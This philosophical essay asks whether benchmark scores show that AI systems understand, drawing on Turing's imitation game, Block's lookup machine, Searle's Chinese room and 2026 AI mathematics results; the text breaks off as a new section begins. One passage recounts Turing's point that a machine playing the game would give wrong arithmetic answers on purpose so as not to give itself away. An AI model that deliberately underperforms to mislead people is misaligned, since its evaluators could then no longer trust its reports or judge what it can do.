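# Can behavioural benchmarks show that an AI system understands?

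## What "understanding" means and what is being asked

Researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly with behavioural benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored only on the system's outputs. Many of the tasks come from examinations or research, and people can hardly get them right without understanding the material, so a high score can seem to show that the system understands it too. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about that conclusion, partly over facts, such as how a system arrives at its answers, and partly over what "understanding" means, since it can refer to a skill, an internal organisation or an experience.

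*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, and all five agents solved the following puzzle. Two players sit in two of three labelled holes. Each knows their own hole but not the other's. They take turns ordering an air strike on any hole, including their own, and the first to hit the opponent wins. A player who strikes their own hole is unharmed. The task is to find the best strategy for each player and how often each wins when both follow it. The puzzle is harder than it looks because a miss can reveal where the attacker is. If players never struck their own holes, the opponent could rule out the hole just struck and their own, which would leave only the attacker's. The best strategy has to weigh the chance of a hit now against what a miss reveals.

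The strongest agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working through the coding tool Codex, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The physicists had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. The scores don't show whether any of the agents understood the game, because Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers. An agent that reasoned about what a miss gives away would get the same mark as one that wrote a script to compute the solution numerically. In their experience, Astra often gets the intermediate physics right too, but the score doesn't include this.

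### How a model answers and how a benchmark scores it

Each agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how an LLM produces text. The software first splits the input into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words; one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can encode the token's possible meanings. Attention layers then adjust each vector according to the surrounding text, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A last step gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats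 the computation for the next token. Many current models produce "reasoning" tokens before the final answer, and an agent can also run programs or search the web and add the results to the text it processes.

Examiners score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer, the "ground truth", and report the share of questions on which the two agree. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas, since two correct formulas can look quite different, and checked the numbers automatically. The score does not depend on the tokens, vectors or scripts behind an answer. Keller and Eisenmann argue that benchmark results establish a step change in what AI can do with automatically checkable text problems, but that what the results reveal about the underlying cognition "remains highly disputed".

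### A sentence, a problem, a subject

Whether an agent understood the three-hole game is really several questions. The agent may have understood the sentences that state the rules. It may have understood this particular problem, including why a miss is informative. Or it may understand game theory, the general study of such contests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* makes a similar distinction between linguistic understanding, which is competence with words and their meanings, understanding why something is so, and understanding a subject matter such as politics.

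Understanding a subject is usually the most demanding kind of understanding. A student who has memorised facts from a textbook may know a lot and understand very little. On many accounts, the student has not grasped the subject, where grasping means taking in a content or seeing how things are connected, not just storing or repeating a statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who understand engines. They can make sense of an engine they have never met before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Understanding why a coffee cup spilled takes much less. It may be enough to connect the spill with the knee that jostled the table.

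A correct answer supports some of these claims more strongly than others. An agent could hardly solve the game if it had mishandled the rules, so the answer is good evidence that it processed the sentences correctly. It is very weak evidence that the agent understands game theory. Even 49 solved problems leave much of physics untested, because a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and found the right question to ask about it. Chandra and colleagues report that current agents do not share physicists' taste in problems, and are not good at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is equally interesting. They acknowledge that they cannot quantify this, and that other physicists may have had different experiences.

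### What understanding is, and what would show it

The review *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of observed distances. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observed distances, and on one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION 76 per cent. Two fictional scientists agree on these scores and on how both programs work, but disagree about which program better understands falling objects. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because he considers test performance at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode treats performance as indirect evidence and chooses EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

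They differ over the constitutive question, the question of what understanding consists in. The evidential question is what would give good reason to believe that understanding is present. It is tempting to slide from a "no" on the first to a "no" on the second: if there is more to understanding than performance, then performance shows nothing. But that does not follow. A fever does not consist in a thermometer reading, and doctors rely on thermometers all the same. What matters for the evidence is how much likelier a score is when understanding is there than when it is not. With U for "the system understands" and S for the score, probability theory gives

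P(U | S) / P(not-U | S) = [P(S | U) / P(S | not-U)] × [P(U) / P(not-U)]

The left side is the odds that the system understands, given its score. The last factor is the odds before anyone saw the score, and the factor in front of it measures the strength of the evidence. The formula requires some estimate of P(S | not-U), the chance that a system without understanding would score equally well, but it doesn't require understanding to consist in achieving the score.

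Examinations work because people are unlikely to pass them without understanding the subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that no one can pass a well-designed game theory exam without understanding, say, Nash equilibria (outcomes in which no player gains by changing strategy alone), because the questions target the ways people misunderstand the subject. If LLMs misunderstand it in other ways, they can pass the exam without understanding. The same mark would then be weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student, and it would take experiments to find out how much weaker.

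Answering "yes" to the constitutive question still leaves the evidential one open. Hardly anyone who identifies understanding with an ability means only the ability to answer the questions on the test. As Chen and colleagues observe, researchers normally attribute understanding of something wider than the benchmark, so the recorded answers are a sample from which they infer a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) opens with the question of what justifies inferring from scores that a model has "mathematical reasoning abilities". Some test-makers do not draw this kind of inference. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) uses the word "understanding" in its title but presents its scores as reflecting observed performance, not underlying competence.

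### A relation between a system and a target

Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. Anyone who asks whether a system understands something therefore has to specify the system, the target and the notion of understanding, and each choice changes what a test must measure.

The system can be a general technique, such as the neural network design that all current LLMs share; a single trained model; a trained model with access to tools, the internet or a person's prompts, which they call an embedded system; or an ensemble, such as a model and a person working together. An ensemble may understand something that none of its members understands. Chandra and colleagues ran every agent both with and without web search. Astra's score fell from 49 to 46, a gap small enough to be noise in a single run. The agent could write and run programs in both conditions,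 so the results concern an embedded system. Testing the trained model by itself would require removing that ability too.

Choosing a system also fixes what counts as the whole and what counts as a part. In 1969, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between personal and subpersonal levels of explanation for people. At the personal level, we ascribe states and acts to the whole person, as in "she understood the question". Subpersonal processing is carried out by parts of a person or system. It explains what the whole does, but is not itself something the whole thinks or understands. Dennett located it at the level "of brains and events in the nervous system" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). When someone recognises a friend's voice on the telephone, parts of their brain analyse sound frequencies, but the person does not. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*,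 counts Dennett's idea among the philosophical foundations of cognitive science and notes that later writers have adapted it to quite different views of the mind. Applied to AI, the distinction raises the possibility that right answers come from processing that the system as a whole does not understand.

An examiner needs to specify what is to be understood just as carefully. Good predictions about objects falling in a vacuum may show an understanding of falling objects in general, or only of falling in a vacuum. To find out whether an agent understands the three-hole game, an examiner could add a fourth hole, or make a strike on one's own hole fatal, and see whether the agent changes its strategy as it should. To test whether it understands game theory as a whole, the examiner would need many other kinds of games.

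On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in performance, and a good test includes unfamiliar cases. For example, LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table, while EQUATION succeeds. On model-based accounts, understanding consists in internal representations or algorithms, so benchmarks can supply only indirect evidence, and a direct test has to examine the inside of the system. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a model-based account with three tiers. At the lowest tier, a model has formed concepts, which connect the many appearances of one thing or property. At the second, it learns facts that link those concepts and keeps track of changes in the world. At the highest, it has replaced a store of memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them, much as EQUATION replaces the table.

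Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that could be added to either account. The first concerns the system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that talking to her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If the therapist understands only the first Alex, an investigator can't tell this from its answers or internal state, and has to check the record of its past. The second requirement is subjective experience, which has no widely accepted measure.

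### Chatbot Z

Philosophers call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness. A being has it if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that being. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, argue that phenomenal consciousness is implicit in the whole debate over whether LLMs understand. They make it explicit with an imagined chatbot, Z, which runs on ordinary hardware and performs only mathematical operations on its input. Anyone may inspect its code, training data and weights. Z excels on every existing language benchmark and will excel on any test devised later, but it seems to have no subjective experience. It is the chatbot counterpart of the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but feels nothing.

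They then define two kinds of understanding. A model *functionally* understands a task T if it performs T at least as well as a human expert in T. It *consciously* understands T if it functionally understands T and is conscious. Under the first definition, Z understands every task anyone can set it, much as chess programs already understand chess. Under the second, Z understands nothing if it has no experience.

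Suppose two people agree on all of Z's code, on every answer it will ever give and on its lack of experience, but one holds that Z understands and the other denies it. No experiment can settle their disagreement, because both already know how it would turn out. They are giving different answers to the constitutive question. In real disputes, people also disagree about what current systems can do and whether they have experiences, but Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern. Some people require competent behaviour, some require internal states that play the right role, and others require a connection with perception and action. The disagreement often comes more from these differing criteria than from any conflict over the evidence.

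The second definition requires the model to be conscious, but the model's experience need not have anything to do with T. A conscious being that reached the right answers through processing it was wholly unaware of would meet both conditions. People who think understanding is itself partly an experience will want a stricter definition.

One objection to the thought experiment is that whether Z understands depends on how it works, not on whether it is conscious. On this view, Z understands if it reasons, but not if it exploits chance correlations in its training data or looks up its answers in an immense table. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z cannot be relying on either shortcut, because it is described as never failing a test. A spurious correlation must fail on some inputs, or it would not be spurious, and a finite memory cannot hold an answer for each of the infinitely many texts that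 a language allows. This reply depends on Z never failing, whereas actual systems have passed finite sets of questions, for which a table or a lucky correlation may be enough. How they work therefore remains relevant.

Others object that Z is impossible, because nothing could perform so well without being conscious. Goldstein and Stanovsky regard this view as compatible with their second definition. Someone who holds it denies that understanding consists in performance, but must still accept a perfect performance as conclusive evidence of conscious understanding.

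## The case for judging by performance, and the lookup-table objection

The case for judging a machine by its performance goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the mathematician Alan Turing (1950). Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one he intended to be closely related but clearer. He reasoned that if the answer to the original question depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll ought to settle it, which is absurd.

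Turing's substitute was the imitation game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Later writers usually describe a simpler game, the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and must pick out the machine.

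Because the answers are typed, looks and voices can't influence the interrogator, who can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's samples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply comes after about 30 seconds and is 100 too low. Turing explains later that a machine playing the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The imitation game and a benchmark therefore both judge a system only by its answers, but the game tests whether they resemble a person's rather than whether they are correct.

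Turing treated success in the imitation game as enough to show thinking, but not as necessary. He considered it a very strong objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and so play badly. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. Many later readers took him to be defining thinking as success in the game. That is less clear, since he called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which suggests that he wanted to drop the word "think" for the time being.

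### Judging other people

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that this standard, taken strictly, rules out knowledge of anyone else's mind, since one could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. In ordinary life people avoid the problem by adopting what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He guessed that Jefferson would sooner accept the imitation game than become a solipsist. He granted that consciousness remained mysterious, but saw no need to solve the mystery before answering his question about machines.

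Turing also pointed out that teachers already use a version of the game in oral examinations, to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examination about the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The candidate explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance", which might be a fair description of a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but would be a strange one for a machine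 that could keep up this conversation.

The example is more persuasive than the appeal to solipsism. An oral examiner chooses each question based on the last answer, so the candidate cannot prepare every answer in advance. The solipsism argument assumes that behaviour is our only evidence about other people, which Konigsberg (2026) disputes in *Beyond Behavior*. When a friend reports a pain, we also know that the friend has a nervous system that responds to injury, learned the word "pain" as a child by being hurt, and belongs to a species in which pain helps survival. These facts support inferring the feeling from the report, but none of them carries over to a machine.

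A commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, makes a similar point about fruit. A glance is usually enough to tell that something in a grocer's shop grew on a plant, but not if the shopper knows that many people have spent a long time making convincing imitations. AI companies train their models on human writing and reward them for answers that people like, so the models may well sound intelligent whether or not they are. In the likelihood formula, P(S | not-U) is higher for a model than for a person when S is fluent conversation. A model might still understand, but it has to do something harder than a person does before its performance supports that conclusion equally well.

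### Understanding as the best explanation

The same commenter calls the step from behaviour to intelligence an inference to the best explanation. In an inference of this kind, one accepts a hypothesis because it would explain the known facts better than its rivals would. Doctors do this when they diagnose an illness from symptoms, and the performance argument becomes much stronger in this form:

1. The system succeeds on a wide range of problems, including many that are new to it.
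2. If it understood the problems, this success would be no surprise.
3. Luck, memory and shortcuts (rules that give right answers on a test without tracking what makes them right) would explain the success less well.
4. So the system probably understands.

Dr Decode could accept this argument, since he too treats performance as indirect evidence. Width counts against a lucky guess or a narrow trick, either of which may work once but is unlikely to work in number theory, contract law and cookery alike. Novelty rules out a memorised answer, because nobody has answered the question before. The argument's weakest step is the third, because the best explanation on a short list may still be false if the list omits the true one.

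### "Going Whole Hog"

The fullest defence of the conclusion is *Going Whole Hog* (2025), in which the philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. The book leaves out consciousness. Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that if someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that mental states come in networks. On their view, anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. Someone who accepts that ChatGPT understands a question therefore has reason to accept that it has most of these other mental states too.

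Cappelen and Dever defend the first premise, which may seem to assume what sceptics deny, by arguing that people establish such things in the same way everywhere else. To find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, one gets Mandarin speakers to talk to her, without waiting for linguists to agree on what a language is. Biologists could identify frogs long before they had a theory of what makes something a frog. Their back-up argument is that humans are excellent at detecting minds, with a success rate Cappelen and Dever would put at well over 99 per cent, and that vast numbers of people who have dealt with LLMs judge that these systems understand them. They conclude that we should believe this judgement unless there is evidence against it.

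They say explicitly that performance is evidence of mental states but does not constitute them, so they think that thought experiments about mindless systems that behave like us, such as John Searle's Chinese room, do not undermine their case. Suppose we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that mere possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt. A sceptic about LLMs likewise needs more than a possibility, and has to identify a feature that minds require, show that LLMs lack it, and show that the lack is decisive.

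Cappelen and Dever do not rest the first premise on an inference to the best explanation. They come closest to one when they reply to an imagined opponent, Adam. He accepts that the chatbot Claude has answered a question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. They say that if Adam is right, the correct answer looks like an unexplained fluke and he has no reason to expect the next one to be correct, whereas both the answer and its reliability make sense if Claude knows some geography.

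This reply is stronger than the argument from detectors. People earned their good record as detectors in a world where anything that could hold a conversation had a human brain, so the record may not extend to machines trained on human conversation. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. But a novelist decides whether a character has a mind, and readers who accept that decision have not detected anything. Early chatbots show that first impressions can mislead. ELIZA, a 1960s program, picked out keywords and returned stock phrases, yet its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Cappelen and Dever reply that such illusions fade within a few exchanges, whereas people have now talked to LLMs at enormous length. This partly answers the worry, but longer conversations help only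 if they would expose the mistake.

The comparison with Jones also needs care, because his innocence is a remote possibility only given that innocent people seldom stand over corpses holding knives, whereas the dispute about LLMs is over how often a system without understanding would talk as well as they do. Cappelen and Dever also call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities, noting that children, who certainly have minds, often talk nonsense. But if a system is more likely to succeed with understanding than without it, it is also more likely to fail without it. Failures must therefore count against understanding if successes count in favour of it, though the evidence may be weak and may concern only one subject.

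Cappelen and Dever have a better answer to the common remark that an LLM is "just autocomplete". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it does not follow that he is just a basketball player. Likewise, a system can predict text and also understand it. The remark would be an objection only if prediction explained everything the system does and left no role for understanding, and Cappelen and Dever say nobody knows how to show this.

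### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Recent mathematics is the hardest case for sceptics, because the problems are new by definition and a computer can check the answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) confirmed the result and a later 76,000-line version.

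Memory cannot explain this success, since there was no proof to remember. AI systems also do more than repeat what experts believe. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two grids of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

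Blind search can't explain how Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a program that submitted every possible text would eventually find one with no understanding at all, but there are far too many texts to try. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^1,000, or about 10^1,699, texts of only 1,000 characters, and the shorter proof has 76,000 lines. Claude must have chosen promising steps far better than chance would, and a grasp of how the parts of the problem fit together would explain how it did so. A sceptic might reply that Claude has only learned which steps tend to work in which situations, but it is hard to say how that differs from functional understanding, at least when no mathematician had met those situations before.

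Two facts limit what the proof shows about Claude on its own. First, by the account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The successful system was therefore initially an ensemble in the sense of Chen and colleagues, and some of the understanding may have been his. Second, one proof shows little about the width of Claude's understanding. The evidence on width comes from djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), which found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the AI successes do not come mainly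 from finding counterexamples.

On 11 September 2026, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal objected to this way of measuring progress in a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but hold that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. For them, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

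They mean the understanding of human mathematicians. In the past, people could rarely settle a famous conjecture without developing ideas that others could learn and use, so a solution was a good sign that the field understood more. A proof of 17 million lines can establish that a theorem is true without helping readers much to understand why. The statement is therefore not evidence that AI systems fail to understand mathematics, since a medallist could sign it while believing that an AI system understands its proofs better than any person does.

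### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) described a machine that would converse perfectly without understanding anything. He used it to argue against the idea that intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason, is "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to whatever anyone says. He worded this idea as charitably as he could, referring to a capacity so that the definition would cover a paralysed person who cannot reply and a clever person who pretends to be stupid.

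1. A typist can produce only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long conversations.
2. A very large and clever team could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly.
3. A simple machine could store the list and use it to converse. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
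4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it has the capacity.
5. The machine has no intelligence.
6. Therefore the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block also concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. He claimed only that some ways of producing the right behaviour are too simple to count as intelligent, not that all intelligent beings must work as humans do. If Martians behaved like us but had quite different psychological mechanisms, he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

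The test could last longer than an hour, because the team could prepare a longer list. There has to be some limit, but no person could pass a test that lasted 500 years either. Because of the limit, Block's machine is also not open to the reply that Goldstein and Stanovsky gave on behalf of Chatbot Z, that a finite memory cannot hold answers to infinitely many texts.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying the first grandmaster's moves against the second and the second's replies against the first. He seems brilliant, but once we know his method, his play is no evidence of intelligence. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. This is hard to reconcile with Block's description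 of the machine, in which every reply within the hour is as sensible as a person's. Block points out that questions about the latest news need not expose the machine, since its makers could have modelled it on a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years, and an intelligent castaway would answer no better.

### How large the table would have to be

Even a very short conversation has an enormous number of variants. If a conversation consists of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, there are 1,000 choices for each word, and so

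1,000^100 = (10^3)^100 = 10^300

possible strings. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom could store a whole conversation, the list would still fill 10^220 universes. Most of the strings are gibberish, but discarding them hardly helps: if only one in 10^100 made sense, 10^200 would remain. Block himself estimated 10^1,500 strings for an hour-long test, on the assumption that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour has room for 100 of them.

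Block also suggested ways to save space. The machine needs only one good reply to each possible remark, so its makers could arrange the conversations as a branching tree and leave out other replies. If the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 words, that cuts the number of complete branches to 1,000^50, or 10^150, which is still far too many to store. He considered adding some of ELIZA's tricks and aiming only for the level of an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. But he conceded that these measures would only postpone the combinatorial explosion, since the machine is meant to substitute memory for intelligence.

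Block's machine can refute a definition of intelligence even if nobody could build it, because a definition has to fit every logically possible case. He added that the machine might even be compatible with physics if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, because then there would be no limit to how much one could store in a small space. An argument against a definition doesn't need that speculation, and the speculation is much too weak to show that a real chatbot might be such a machine.

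Physical impossibility matters a great deal for the evidential question. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a memorising machine could sustain a conversation, given how much information space and time can hold and transmit. Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, replaced an earlier estimate based on the age of the universe with a shorter one that also allows for communication time. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as no more than a few seconds. A judge who has talked to a machine for an hour can therefore be sure that it is not working from a complete list.

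A machine might still have a partial lookup table. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, answers this by treating the test as statistical evidence, not as a logical proof. Suppose a machine has stored good replies to half of all the questions a judge might ask, and the judge picks 20 independently and at random. The chance that it has a reply to all 20 is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Such a machine could pass, but a judge who ignored that possibility would almost never be wrong.

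The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that the resources a lookup table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. In the 1,000-word example, each extra word from the interrogator makes the tree 1,000 times larger. If every program that passed the Turing test had to grow in this way, no computer could pass a long one. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes that mathematicians cannot at present prove that no program can do better than the table. Current LLMs are a strong reason to think that one can, because they converse sensibly for thousands of words with fairly modest memories. A model with ten trillion 16-bit weights would occupy 1.6 × 10^14 bits, which is far too little to store its side of every possible conversation.

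Compact size is therefore evidence in its own right. A small system that answers a vast range of questions must exploit regularities in the subject, as EQUATION does by using one formula for falling objects where LOOK-UP uses a table. Block anticipated a version of this reply, which defines intelligence as sensible conversation without an exponential explosion. He answered that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He is right about the definition, but his answer is no objection to treating behaviour and size together as evidence of good internal organisation.

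He also argued that compactness would not be enough. If a computer worked out what a philosopher would type by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body, its program would not need to grow with the conversation. Yet in Block's view, the computer would not be doing philosophy. He admitted that he had not fully argued for this, and intuitions about this case are much less steady than those about the list. A machine that reproduces every process in a thinker's brain has not replaced thought with memory, and it is far from obvious that it lacks anything thinking requires.

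The argument from size has a more serious limit when applied to benchmarks, because it depends on how many questions the examiner *could* have asked. A judge in a Turing test can ask almost anything, but a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. A table of answers to 1,000 published questions has 1,000 entries and fits easily on a phone. If a test's questions may have leaked into a model's training data, something close to Block's machine is a realistic rival explanation for a high score. It is not a realistic explanation for passing an oral examination or proving a conjecture that nobody had proved before.

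### Whose intelligence is it?

When the storing machine makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list. One could reply to Block that the performance is still a reliable sign of intelligence, and that he has only shown that the intelligence is not in the machine. Block largely agrees, writing that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. The machine resembles a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without being intelligent, except that the people who wrote the machine's replies never hear the questions.

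This reply does not justify inferring the system's own understanding from its performance, because an examiner wants to know who or what understands, and the reply concedes that it may not be the machine. The machine lacks intelligence because its processing is too simple, not because of where its list came from. Block notes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if the list had come into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers.

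Another commenter at Leiter Reports raises the same worry about LLMs, holding that the people whose writings the software aggregates are intelligent and the software is not. Learning from intelligent people cannot by itself be the problem, since every educated person has done it. Block likewise argues that if engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to its parents. The useful test is whether someone else had already worked out the particular answer, as someone always had for the storing machine. An LLM that explains a textbook proof may be repeating the textbook. Neither Alpöge nor anyone else had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to repeat, although some of the ideas certainly came from him and earlier mathematicians.

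### The charge of behaviourism

Block aimed his argument at behaviourism, the view that talk of the mind is really talk of behaviour, or that science should study only behaviour. In April 2026 Konigsberg accused AI evaluation of repeating psychology's behaviourist period. Many psychologists treated internal mental processes as outside science from 1913, when John B. Watson published his manifesto, until the late 1950s. Their experiments were rigorous but could not explain how children learn language or how people plan. Konigsberg traces a similar restriction in AI to Turing. Researchers give benchmarks names like "reasoning", score the outputs, and report that a high-scoring model reasons.

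Konigsberg's central argument is that any output could have been produced by several mechanisms, which may include reasoning, memory and shortcuts, and someone who sees only the output cannot tell which one produced it. He argues that better benchmarks cannot remove this limitation, because it applies to any evaluation that looks only at inputs and outputs. He wants researchers to keep testing behaviour but to add evidence about process, some of it from mechanistic interpretability, which works out which internal representations and computations produce a model's outputs.

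The best answer to Konigsberg starts from his own examples. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an imaginary creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and the children called them "wugs". They had never heard the word, so they must have been applying a rule. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. Response times rose linearly with the angle, by about a second for every 60 degrees, which suggests that people were turning the object in their minds. Konigsberg rightly presents these studies as part of psychology's escape from behaviourism, but the experimenters still recorded behaviour. They learned about the mental process by choosing tasks on which different processes would lead to different behaviour.

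His own proposals for AI often work in the same way. To tell reasoning from memorising, Konigsberg suggests comparing problems that have a familiar structure and new content with problems that have a new structure and familiar content. That would be a better benchmark, scored on outputs. His formula allows for this once there is more than one question. The mechanisms compatible with answers o₁, o₂ and o₃ are those in

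M(o₁) ∩ M(o₂) ∩ M(o₃),

the mechanisms that could have produced all three, and each well-chosen question can make this set smaller. Block's table survives any finite series of questions, because its makers can always add the answers, but for an open-ended series it is too big to exist. Other rivals may survive too, and evidence from inside the model can help to eliminate them.

So judging by performance need not be behaviourism, if the examiner treats behaviour as evidence about the process and not as a substitute for it. Konigsberg's charge does apply to the common practice of reporting a score on a fixed set of questions as a measure of "reasoning" without asking what else could have produced it. Anyone who does this takes the third step of the inference to the best explanation for granted.

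## The Chinese room argument and its replies

Block thought his storing machine lacked intelligence because its processing was too simple. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that a more sophisticated program would be no better. He opposed "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

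Searle's main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger can infer that he did not. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about what happens in restaurants. Some people concluded that it understood the story.

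### A man with a rulebook

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. He follows the rules to match symbols in one batch with symbols in another, and to choose which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a "script", a "story" and "questions". They call the rules a "program" and the symbols he hands back "answers". In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

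The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers look equally good. Yet he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the core of the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
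2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

A "computing system" here is anything that can run a program, including a person. The conclusion follows if both premises are about the same system, and most of the dispute is over whether they are. The second premise looks true if the system is the man alone, but if it also includes his rulebook and notes, his ignorance of Chinese may not settle whether the system understands it.

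Searle rejected the objection that the word "understand" is too vague for the argument to work. He understood English well, French less well, German even less well, and Chinese not at all. The argument needs only clear cases of understanding and of its absence. He thought Schank's computer, like his car and his adding machine, had no understanding at all.

### Form and content

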